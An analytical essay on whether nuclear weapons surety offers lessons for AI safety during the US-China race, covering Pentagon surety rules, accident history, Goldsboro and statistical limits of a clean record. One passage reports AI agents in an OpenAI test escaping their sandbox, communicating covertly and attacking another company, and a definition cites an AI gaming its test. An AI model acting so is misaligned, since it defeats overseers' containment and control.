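# Nuclear surety and AI safety: where the comparison breaks down under great-power competition

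## What nuclear surety is and why it is compared with AI safety

Nuclear surety is the American term for the measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Some are built into the warhead, such as barriers that keep stray electricity away from the detonators. Others are guards, coded locks, background checks, and rules about who may go near a weapon and who must accompany them. All are meant to ensure that a weapon never explodes by accident or without an order from someone entitled to give it.

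The United States developed most of these measures during the Cold War, while it competed with the Soviet Union to field more weapons and deliver them faster. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, though a few accidents came close. People now cite that record in arguments about AI because the United States and China are in a race that looks similar. Optimists take the record as a sign that rivals can race and still control a dangerous technology. Pessimists point to the near misses and attribute the record to luck. Both views assume that AI systems resemble warheads in the ways that determined the nuclear outcome.

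### Safety, security and use control

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook, gives a full public account of the subject. It says in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term, and then discusses surety as safety, security and control. The directive it cites, the department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), uses the same three words. The department replaced that directive in December 2024 with an instruction, the *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program*. The accompanying press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, describes the change as an update of four surety standards and a closer tie between surety and cybersecurity.

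The Departments of Energy and Defense share the work. The Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, designs, builds and dismantles the weapons, while the military has custody of them for most of their lives. Whoever has custody is responsible for controlling a weapon's movement and access to it. The Department of Energy sets its own surety standards in Order 452.1E. A separate Department of Energy order (2009) explains how the two departments settle disagreements, starting with their staffs and ending, if necessary, at the joint Nuclear Weapons Council.

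Suppose a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashes and catches fire. Preventing a nuclear explosion in that fire is a matter of safety, which covers accidents, errors and acts of nature. The Department of Defense uses a low threshold for a nuclear detonation, counting any nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT. A fire can scatter plutonium without coming near that threshold, so the absence of accidental detonations does not mean that accidents have done no harm.

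Security means keeping the bomb away from anyone who tries to steal it. The department's standard is to deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, to take any action necessary to get the weapon back immediately. Much of the effort goes into checking the department's own people. Anyone with unescorted access must pass a screening that includes a medical evaluation, a security investigation and an interview, and supervisors re-evaluate them periodically. The two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever someone works on a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized.

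Use control is meant to stop someone who already has the weapon, whether a thief or a soldier authorized to be near it, from setting it off without authority. The best-known device is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock in or on the weapon that prevents it from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. Missile crews similarly need a code from outside to launch, which a crew acting on its own initiative would not have. Not every weapon has all these features, and the categories overlap somewhat (the department's definition of safety also mentions unauthorized actions). But a crash, a theft and a rogue officer are different problems, and a measure that solves one may not help with the others.

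### Always and never

The Department of Defense reduces nuclear surety to two requirements. A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Political scientist Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) treats it as a dilemma, because steps that serve one requirement tend to weaken the other.

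A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a weapon has one lock, which opens by mistake with probability *p* and jams when it should open with probability *q*. If a second, independent lock is added, an accident requires both locks to open by mistake, which has probability *p*². But a jam in either lock stops the weapon from working, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)², or roughly 2*q*. If *p* and *q* are both one in a thousand, the second lock makes an accident a thousand times less likely and a failure to work about twice as likely. That is a very good trade for someone who mostly fears accidents, but a worse one for a general who fears that the enemy will strike first and that his own missiles won't work.

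The real trade-offs are more complicated than two locks in a row. Some explosives are so insensitive that a fire or a bullet is very unlikely to set them off, but they are heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind, so designers have left them out of some weapons to meet military requirements. PALs create a similar problem, because withholding the code from a rogue officer means that a loyal one may not get it in time if an attack has cut him off from his superiors. The department's use-control policy aims both to guarantee presidential control and to allow prompt authorized use.

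The conflict is less severe because the "always" half applies only in the conditions a weapon is meant to operate in. In what the department calls an abnormal environment, such as a crash, a lightning strike or a shipboard fire, the weapon has to stay safe but isn't expected to remain fully reliable. The department limits the odds that it will fail to stay safe, in some cases to one in a million per accident. Designers can therefore include parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inoperable, which makes it much safer with very little loss of reliability.

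### The AI terms, and the race

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a network and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the valuable part because anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

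An AI agent pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code and the internet, unlike a simple chatbot, which just answers questions. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment doesn't require malice or anything like consciousness. For example, a system is misaligned if it games its test instead of doing the work its developers wanted.

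The main American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. These are companies, but their governments have taken an interest. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US government restricts the export of advanced chips to China and has recently intervened in the release of models too. According to *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the government imposed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026, forcing the company to cut off access to both.

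In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. His company is racing to build powerful AI, so he is not a neutral judge of how much it matters. But if officials in Washington and Beijing think he is even partly right, they have a strong reason to hurry.

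### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and what for

The comparison became popular in 2023, when leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Since then people have used the comparison to support quite different policies.

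Amodei has used the nuclear analogy in more than one way. The Irish Times (2026) reports that he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which is an argument for export controls. He is more cautious about domestic regulation, where he thinks the best analogy for now is to cars, airplanes or drugs. He wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block unsafe releases. He thinks the most powerful systems might look more like weaponizable nuclear materials only later, "perhaps relatively soon", and then call for harsher measures. Retellings tend to omit that condition. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, the Romanian news site Digi24's summary of a Foreign Affairs essay on the analogy, reports that Amodei describes today's strongest models as such materials.

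John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said on June 30, 2026 that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", which The Straits Times took as a tacit defence of the new controls on releases. Yet he has also said that the CIA must move fast in adopting AI and cannot wait for a risk-free approach, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since most uses of AI inside an intelligence agency are nothing like a weapon, but it would be strange to hear an official talk about warheads the way Ratcliffe talks about adopting AI.

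Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, notes in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the United States does not let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons. He argues that it therefore should not leave companies almost unregulated while they develop AI, which their own executives call comparably dangerous.

The big historical analogies get most of the attention. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is popular with people who want AI sooner. A congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme on that model in 2024, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both examples come from the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons, who thinks the nuclear analogy is steering AI policy off course (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Mint's *Sam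 Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes the simpler objection that the government started and ran the original project.

Other writers draw on deterrence, the threat of retaliation that is supposed to have kept the superpowers from attacking each other. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials regularly look to Cold War deterrence theory, and to the brief American monopoly on the bomb, for clues about AI that surpasses humans in every field. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that people invoke the nuclear arms race partly because they know that it was managed and the West won, so the analogy implies a comforting ending that nobody has to state or defend. The same objection applies to anyone who cites the surety record just because it turned out well.

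Those who want international oversight of AI prefer the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both held it up as a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the idea, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

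Surety is narrower than any of these, because it concerns only whether a country can control the weapons it already has. The Manhattan Project aimed to build a weapon quickly, deterrence concerns what a rival will do, and the IAEA is concerned with who else might get the bomb. Even if a government won its arms race, deterred its enemy and accepted every inspection, a fire where it stores its bombs could still destroy a town.

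The surety comparison is about whether methods that kept nuclear weapons safe would work on AI. Research on the use of AI inside nuclear forces addresses a separate question, whether AI makes those weapons less safe. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) weighs the benefits and drawbacks of using AI in tasks that range from maintenance to operational planning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) discusses the November 2024 agreement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that AI must never supplant human judgment in the decision to launch.

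### Surety for AI

In her War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons applies the handbook's definition of surety to AI companies, and also makes an argument about how much power a few company heads hold. Her central claim is that if advanced models pose the existential threat that some experts claim, they deserve the same level of surety as nuclear weapons. She doubts that they can get it, because states go to great lengths to keep their warheads in custody, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. She does credit the companies with some modest precautions, such as giving a small group of trusted users early access to Mythos 5 so that they could patch weaknesses in their own systems.

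Gibbons's main evidence is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents set up an unauthorized message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They then exploited a weakness to get out of the sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face for information that would help with their task. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. She wants stricter sandboxes in the near term, and beyond that perhaps delays to public releases and tight limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

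One incident isn't enough to support the general conclusion, and this one was partly due to an ordinary security hole that OpenAI could have closed. But it is revealing because it doesn't fit easily into the Pentagon's categories. Some AI risks do. Protecting model weights from theft, which Amodei wants the law to require, is security in the old sense, and stopping a customer from using a model to plan a cyberattack at least resembles use control. But nobody stole OpenAI's agents, and the people running the test were authorized to run it. That leaves safety, where the standard threats are fires, crashes and lightning. Unlike the agents, these don't look for a way around the barrier.

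## The argument from the nuclear record and how strong its evidence is

Written out step by step, the hopeful argument from the Cold War record goes like this:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union competed hard to build and deploy nuclear weapons.
2. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or without authority.
3. So rivals can race and still keep a dangerous technology safe.
4. The AI race between the United States and China is like the nuclear race in the ways that kept the weapons from exploding.
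5. So the United States and China can race and still keep AI safe.

The pessimistic argument starts from the same place:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union competed hard to build and deploy nuclear weapons.
2. Competition led them to handle the weapons in ways that caused accidents, and some of those accidents came close to a nuclear explosion.
3. So competition leads rivals to take risks that they don't fully control.
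4. The AI race is like the nuclear race in the ways that produced the accidents.
5. So the AI race will produce near-disasters too, and sooner or later perhaps a disaster.

Step 3 of the hopeful argument is the claim that safe racing is possible, and one example is enough to prove it. But that will reassure hardly anyone, because people want to know whether safe racing is likely, and a single race is weak evidence of that. The pessimistic argument has a similar weakness. It relies on near-disasters that did not become disasters, so its strength depends heavily on how close they came.

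According to Digi24's summary, the Foreign Affairs essay on the nuclear analogy argues that luck explains much of why the world has only nine nuclear states and has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. The essay is responding to the many people who conclude from this record that the world has found a workable balance.

### Which differences matter

Critics of the comparison usually attack step 4 by listing differences, for example that warheads are metal objects built by governments while models are software built by companies. Such a list proves little unless someone shows that the differences affect the conclusion.

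An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows why we can't judge an analogy by counting differences. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but this difference makes life on Mars at that time more plausible because cold hinders life.

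The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an argument from analogy needs a causal link, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome. She added that the known case's essential properties and causes must not be among the known differences between the two cases. Under Paul Bartha's account (2010), one first identifies what connects the features to the outcome in the known case, and then checks whether any "critical disanalogy" would break that connection in the new case.

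A difference between nuclear weapons and AI is critical if it removes or reverses a cause of the outcome being inferred. Otherwise it only changes the setting. For example, a warhead is a heavy object, while a model is a file. That difference is critical if the bulk of warheads helped keep them out of the wrong hands, but it has no bearing on whether political leaders tend to cut corners when they fear a rival. A difference can therefore weaken the hopeful argument without affecting the pessimistic one, or the reverse.

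Not everyone thinks such tests are precise enough. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* criticises Bartha for relying on ambiguous words such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical". John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule for analogies exists, and thinks the strength of each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases. Norton's point is a good one, but it does little to weaken the test used here. The test requires anyone who cites a difference to name the cause it affects, and the particular facts then have to settle the matter.

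*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The studies of domestic safety draw mostly on nuclear power, aviation and other regulated industries, so they give little attention to the surety of weapons. Hatz's central finding is that researchers often use the analogy in ways that don't rely on AI and nuclear technology being similar. They borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. They also use nuclear history to make radical proposals respectable, or to identify measures that succeeded with warheads but would fail with AI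 because the two are so different.

She is right about those uses, but they don't support either of the arguments above. Both are predictions of how one race will go based on how another went, and such predictions need the causes to match. Hatz herself reports warnings from the literature that there was only one nuclear arms race, that history doesn't directly show what would otherwise have happened, and that the surviving records may be biased. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, likewise thinks that nuclear history offers lessons but no blueprints.

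Applying the test requires knowing why no weapon exploded. It makes sense to ask whether AI has anything equivalent to the barriers inside the weapons only if those barriers, rather than luck, prevented an explosion.

### Thirty-two accidents

The standard source is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, which researchers from the Departments of Defense and Energy compiled in the winter of 1980–81. They found 32 accidents and no full or partial nuclear detonations. They defined accidents broadly, to include the loss or theft of a weapon, a fire, radioactive contamination, an explosion of the weapon's conventional explosives, and an "implied" hazard to the public.

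Some of these accidents did serious harm. In August 1950 a B-29 carrying a bomb crashed in California and burned for 12 to 15 minutes before the bomb's high explosive went off. Nineteen people died in the crash or the explosion. At Palomares in Spain, in 1966, a bomber with four bombs collided with its refuelling tanker. The explosives in two of the bombs detonated on the ground and released radioactive material, and about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation had to be shipped to the United States for storage. At Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, a repairman dropped a wrench socket into a missile silo and it punctured a fuel tank on the missile. The fuel vapours exploded more than eight hours later and killed one man, but the warhead remained intact.

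However, only half of the 32 accidents on the list are evidence about the risk of a nuclear explosion. By the summaries' own descriptions, the other 16 involved weapons with no nuclear capsule inside or only parts of weapons. Early bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which crews normally kept out of the weapon until they needed it. In 1957 a bomb fell through the bomb-bay doors of a B-36 near Albuquerque and blew a crater 25 feet across, but its capsule was elsewhere on the aircraft, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Keeping the capsule separate was a success for surety of a kind, but the military gave it up because it wanted weapons ready for immediate use. From the late 1950s it introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the nuclear material built in.

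All but one of the accidents happened before the summer of 1968. Early that year a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air. The Department of Defense attributes the change to the accidents, the cost, and new missiles that made the flights less necessary. After that, weapons had far fewer chances to be in a plane crash, so accidents have hardly tested the safety features that designers introduced from the late 1960s onwards. Those features can't explain most of the clean record, because most of the accidents happened before they existed.

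The number 32 depends partly on what counts as an accident. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) report in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that the official count was 17 in 1968, and that the final list omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962. The Pentagon's researchers dropped two events from the 1968 list, including one in which a warhead fell eight feet and was dented. One accident at sea in 1968 has no description because its details were still classified. The list also covers only American weapons. The Soviet Union had nuclear accidents too, as the Nuclear Museum's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) notes, but there is no comparable official list of them.

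### Goldsboro, 1961

One accident is documented well enough to show how close it came to a nuclear detonation. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert lost its right wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell out as the plane broke up.

A Mark 39 could explode only after a series of steps meant to confirm that it had been dropped on purpose. A crew member pulled a cord to remove a pin, which armed a small generator. As the bomb left the aircraft, a cable pulled free and the generator supplied power. Air-pressure switches then operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran, and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, the impact crushed a switch, which sent the signal to fire.

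One of the Goldsboro bombs went through all of this without anyone operating it. According to a classified 1987 review, quoted at length in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), the bomb bay twisted as the aircraft came apart and pulled the pin out. The fall caused the rest. A switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit prevented the explosion, because it needed a 28-volt signal to move from "safe" to "arm" and never got one.

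The other bomb's parachute didn't open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery and it was further from exploding. But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified reports, includes an unpleasant detail about it. The impact turned this bomb's own safety switch to "armed". It also broke the switch's contacts, which would have had to be intact for the bomb to go off. (Official accounts still differ on what happened to this bomb. The 1987 review records that its conventional explosives detonated, whereas the Pentagon's summary says that there was no explosion.)

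Parker Jones of Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, later reviewed the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only the switch remained. Jones explained that a disintegrating B-52 is likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion". Several of the mechanisms blocked detonation only until there were signs of a deliberate drop, and a bomb falling out of a broken aircraft produces most of the same signs. They therefore gave much less protection than the same number of unrelated mechanisms would have.

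The record doesn't show how likely it was that the switch would hold. Sandia's engineers remark in an internal film that one could say "the bomb worked exactly like designed", but they also mention some thirty incidents in which switches of this type had operated unintentionally. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told a meeting in 1963 that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion. Thirty unintended operations would be alarming among a few hundred switches and much less so among many thousands over years of service, and the published accounts don't give the total. Even the total would be hard to interpret, because an ordinary malfunction on a parked aircraft is little evidence of how a switch would behave in a bomb that is hitting the ground.

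### Good organisations or good luck

Goldsboro can support either of two theories about dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that a serious accident is bound to happen eventually, however careful people are, in a system so complex that its parts interact in ways nobody foresees and so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated and can fail in new ways.

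High-reliability theorists, many of them at Berkeley, studied organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work every day with few disasters. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes, and leaders who put safety first. On this view, a well-run organisation can operate a hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents.

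The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected nuclear weapons to be a hard case for Perrow's theory, since nobody doubted the military's discipline or the importance of preventing accidents, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Yet he found many more dangerous incidents than the clean record suggested, and concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide.

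His account of the Thule crash shows why. The bomber was there partly to prevent a false alarm: if communications with the base's early-warning radar failed, the crew could report whether the base still existed. But this safety measure also created a new way for a war to begin. If a bomb had exploded when the aircraft crashed near the base, it could have cut off contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, and commanders in the United States might have taken this for the start of a Soviet attack.

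Sagan's examples are strong evidence that backups can be dangerous, but they don't show how often that happens. The broader dispute is hard to settle because either side can explain almost any history. If nothing explodes, high-reliability theorists can say that the system worked, and Perrow's followers can say that it hasn't failed yet. Sagan got further than most by looking at how organisations behaved in particular incidents, instead of only at whether the incidents ended badly. People on both sides still tend to judge the size of the risk from the absence of explosions, so it matters how much that absence can prove.

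### What zero explosions can prove

Suppose that each accident has the same chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, independently of the others. The chance that 32 accidents cause no explosion is then (1 − *p*)³². If *p* were 9%, that chance would be about 5%, and it would be even lower for any higher *p*. Statisticians would therefore call 9% the 95% upper bound on *p*. Dividing three by the number of accidents gives approximately the same bound.

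Nine per cent is an upper bound, and the true figure may be much lower, but 32 accidents are too few to show that. Showing by this method that the chance is no more than one in a million, the kind of figure the Pentagon demands, would take about three million accidents without an explosion, and the United States had about one accident a year.

The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Leaving out the accidents in which a nuclear explosion was impossible raises the bound to 17%. Broader definitions lower it. One is to count every weapon involved in an incident. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 such American weapons between 1950 and 1968. Another is to count every weapon once for each year it existed. Declassified yearly totals for the US stockpile add up to roughly 600,000 weapon-years for 1950 to 1980.

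| What counts as one trial | Trials without a nuclear explosion | 95% upper bound per trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any accident on the Pentagon's list | 32 | 9% |
| A listed accident in which a nuclear explosion was not ruled out | 16 | 17% |
| A weapon involved in an incident, 1950–1968 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| One weapon in the stockpile for one year, 1950–1980 | about 600,000 | 0.0005% |

Even the bound in the last row, one in 200,000, would allow an accidental explosion about every eight years in a stockpile the size of the United States' in 1980, which had about 24,000 weapons. The rows with more trials are no more reassuring than those with fewer, because the bound multiplied by the number of trials comes to about three in every row. An expected total of three explosions is roughly the most that is compatible with seeing none.

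The clean record rules out the idea that the bombs would go off at the slightest knock. If each of the 16 relevant accidents had a 50% chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the odds against seeing none would be about 65,000 to one. But if the chance were 5% per accident, which would be appalling for a hydrogen bomb, there would still be a 44% chance of a clean record.

All of this assumes that the trials were independent and alike, and they weren't. The 16 accidents involved at least 29 weapons, but these don't count as 29 independent trials, since the four bombs at Palomares came out of the same collision. Most of the 600,000 weapon-years were spent in storage, so they provide little evidence about bombs in burning aircraft. Weapons of one type share their design flaws, so if one switch is vulnerable to a certain kind of crash, they all are. According to a history that the National Security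 Archive (2022) obtained, Los Alamos scientists worried in 1960 and again in 1975 that one accidental detonation might set off the weapons next to it, a problem they called POPCORN.

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If every accidental explosion would have started a war that left no one to write history, anyone looking back would find a clean record whether the risk had been one in ten or one in ten million, so the record would be no evidence about the risk. The problem is much smaller for a single explosion. If the Goldsboro bomb had gone off, it would have been a catastrophe for North Carolina, but historians would have known about it. The bias is more serious the more likely an accident was to lead to war. People at the time did not dismiss that possibility, and a 1959 Sandia study warned that an accident might be mistaken for the start of a surprise attack. The 81 years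 without a nuclear war are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of years without an accidental explosion.

### Why the confidence had to come from engineering

Engineers can do better than this because they don't have to wait for accidents. They can burn, crush and electrocute the parts of a weapon in a laboratory as often as they can afford to. Suppose a weapon has two independent barriers, like the two locks in the earlier calculation, and each fails in one crash out of a thousand. About 3,000 successful tests of each barrier would be enough to support that rate, and therefore a rate of one in a million for the pair. Engineers would need about 6,000 tests in total, instead of three million accidents.

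Everything then depends on whether the barriers are independent, which testing them one at a time can't establish. Establishing it requires understanding how each barrier works and what could defeat both at once. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation of a sealed-pit weapon a "negligible factor", partly because setting one off required four separate control mechanisms. That summer a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper safety controls, the probability "approaches zero". Less than three years later, a single crash at Goldsboro defeated most of the barriers at once. The 1958 assurances were also a form of engineering analysis, but a poor one, because whoever made them had apparently not thought hard enough about what happens to a bomb when the bomber carrying it breaks apart.

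By the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers had studied the problem more closely and become less confident in the weapons' safety. A formal review of the stockpile found that in some abnormal environments nobody could predict when a weapon might detonate, or even show how unsafe it was. Applied strictly, this finding could have meant replacing every weapon in the stockpile. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the 1987 review, senior officials decided that because no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to "do more studies" and improve safety gradually as better weapons arrived.

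Replacing the entire stockpile would have been enormously expensive, and there may have been decent reasons for going slowly, but the clean record wasn't one of them. By then it consisted of 15 accidents in which a nuclear explosion was not ruled out, and 15 such accidents without an explosion are compatible with a risk of nearly one in five per accident. The decision disturbed the engineers, who later identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979. William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about 30 years, wrote in 2001 that the public should understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

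## Known physical failure modes and unexplained model behaviour

A modern nuclear warhead has a core of plutonium, called the pit, inside a shell of ordinary high explosive. For a nuclear explosion, several things have to happen in a fixed order:

1. Arming signals reach the weapon's electrical system and pass through its safety switches.
2. The firing circuit sends a burst of energy to the detonators.
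3. The detonators set off the high explosive evenly all around the pit.
4. The blast squeezes the pit inwards until a nuclear chain reaction starts.
5. In a hydrogen bomb, this first nuclear explosion sets off a second and much larger one.

Each step toward a nuclear explosion depends on the one before it, so reliably blocking any one of them prevents the explosion. Nobody can list every way a bomber might crash, but no crash can cause a nuclear explosion unless electricity reaches the detonators or something else sets off the explosive.

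If stray electricity reached the detonators, the remaining steps would follow as designed and produce a full nuclear explosion. A fire or hard impact could also set off the high explosive without any electrical signal. That detonation would start at one point on the shell instead of all around it, and would squeeze the pit unevenly. In a well-designed weapon, this would scatter plutonium but produce almost no nuclear yield.

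### Strong links and weak links

At Goldsboro, a short circuit in the damaged aircraft could have supplied the signal needed to operate the last switch. In 1972 Sandia developed a better arrangement called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS. Two Sandia engineers have published accounts of it. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* tells its history, and Wolfgang's *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012) follows the signals through an imaginary warhead.

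The firing parts sit inside a metal enclosure that keeps outside electricity away from them, and switches called strong links control the electrical path into it. One lets electricity through when it receives a coded signal from the crew, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight to the target. Designers choose signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce. They avoid 440-volt, three-phase power, for example, because it is a common commercial supply. The crew's signal is a complex pattern that isn't stored anywhere in the weapon, and a strong link that receives the wrong pattern locks itself permanently.

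Tests and analysis give engineers confidence that a single strong link will fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, the probabilities multiply, so both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million. Wolfgang explains that nobody could verify a single part to that standard, because the tests would use up more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons. But a long fuel fire would eventually ruin both links, so their failures would not be independent.

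The designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails early. It might be a capacitor that stops working at a much lower temperature than the strong links do. It sits near the strong links so that the same heat reaches both. Wolfgang compares this to putting a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream melts before the lock softens, and in the same way the weak link disables the weapon before the strong links fail. Engineers don't have to know how a fire will start or how hot it will get, as long as the weak link always fails first, which they can check by heating the parts.

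### The 1968 requirements

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, set numerical limits on the risk in the spring of 1968. Until then, according to Weaver, it was often unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies assumed in their calculations that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of one. An early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes, and recommended limits of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 years for atomic bombs.

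The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints Walske's wording, which comes to this:

| Situation | Highest permitted probability | Counted per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal storage and operation | One in a billion that the weapon detonates prematurely | Weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire | One in a million that the weapon detonates prematurely | Exposure or accident |
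| High explosive detonates from any one point | One in a million that the nuclear yield exceeds four pounds of TNT | Such a detonation |

The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives a "prearm" signal, which for a missile warhead can be the acceleration of launch. The second assumes that an accident has happened and doesn't limit how many occur. Designers have to meet the third, known as one-point safety, through the shape and materials of the nuclear parts alone, because a separate safety device such as a switch can't help once the explosive has detonated.

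These limits are strict. If each of the roughly 24,000 weapons in the 1980 stockpile met the first limit, the chance that any of them would go off in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about one in 40,000. If there were one accident a year, each involving one weapon, the second limit would allow an accidental nuclear explosion about once in a million years.

### How well understood were the failures?

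The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists in Washington. They described the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons as "certain and comparatively well-understood", and those of AI as uncertain and changing. Their description of nuclear risks is fair for the use of weapons, since the effects of a hydrogen bomb on a city are well known. But for decades, even the people who built the weapons understood accidents much less well.

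In 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at an Indiana air base and caught fire. Wolfgang notes that the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated. A few years later, Sandia's new safety group started burning circuit boards, wires and switches to see what would happen. Weaver reports that the results shocked even the safety engineers. Boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group filled a room with burned boards to show managers and visiting defence officials. These parts were supposed to keep electricity away from the detonators, and some weapons that relied on them had been in service for about ten years.

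In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell to review weapon safety. By then engineers had known how to fix the electrical problem for well over a decade, but only 52% of the stockpile had ENDS. The panel singled out the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. Specialists had warned since 1974 that an engine fire or a runway collision might scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The Defense Secretary took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public.

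The panel also had newer evidence. Computers had become at least a hundred times faster since the 1970s, and in the previous three years designers had begun to simulate the start of a nuclear explosion in three dimensions. Earlier programs worked in two, which meant treating the explosion as more symmetrical than a real accident would be. The panel found that the older models had been inadequate and in some cases misleading. For some warheads already in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had estimated. (Which warheads they were is in a classified part of the report.)

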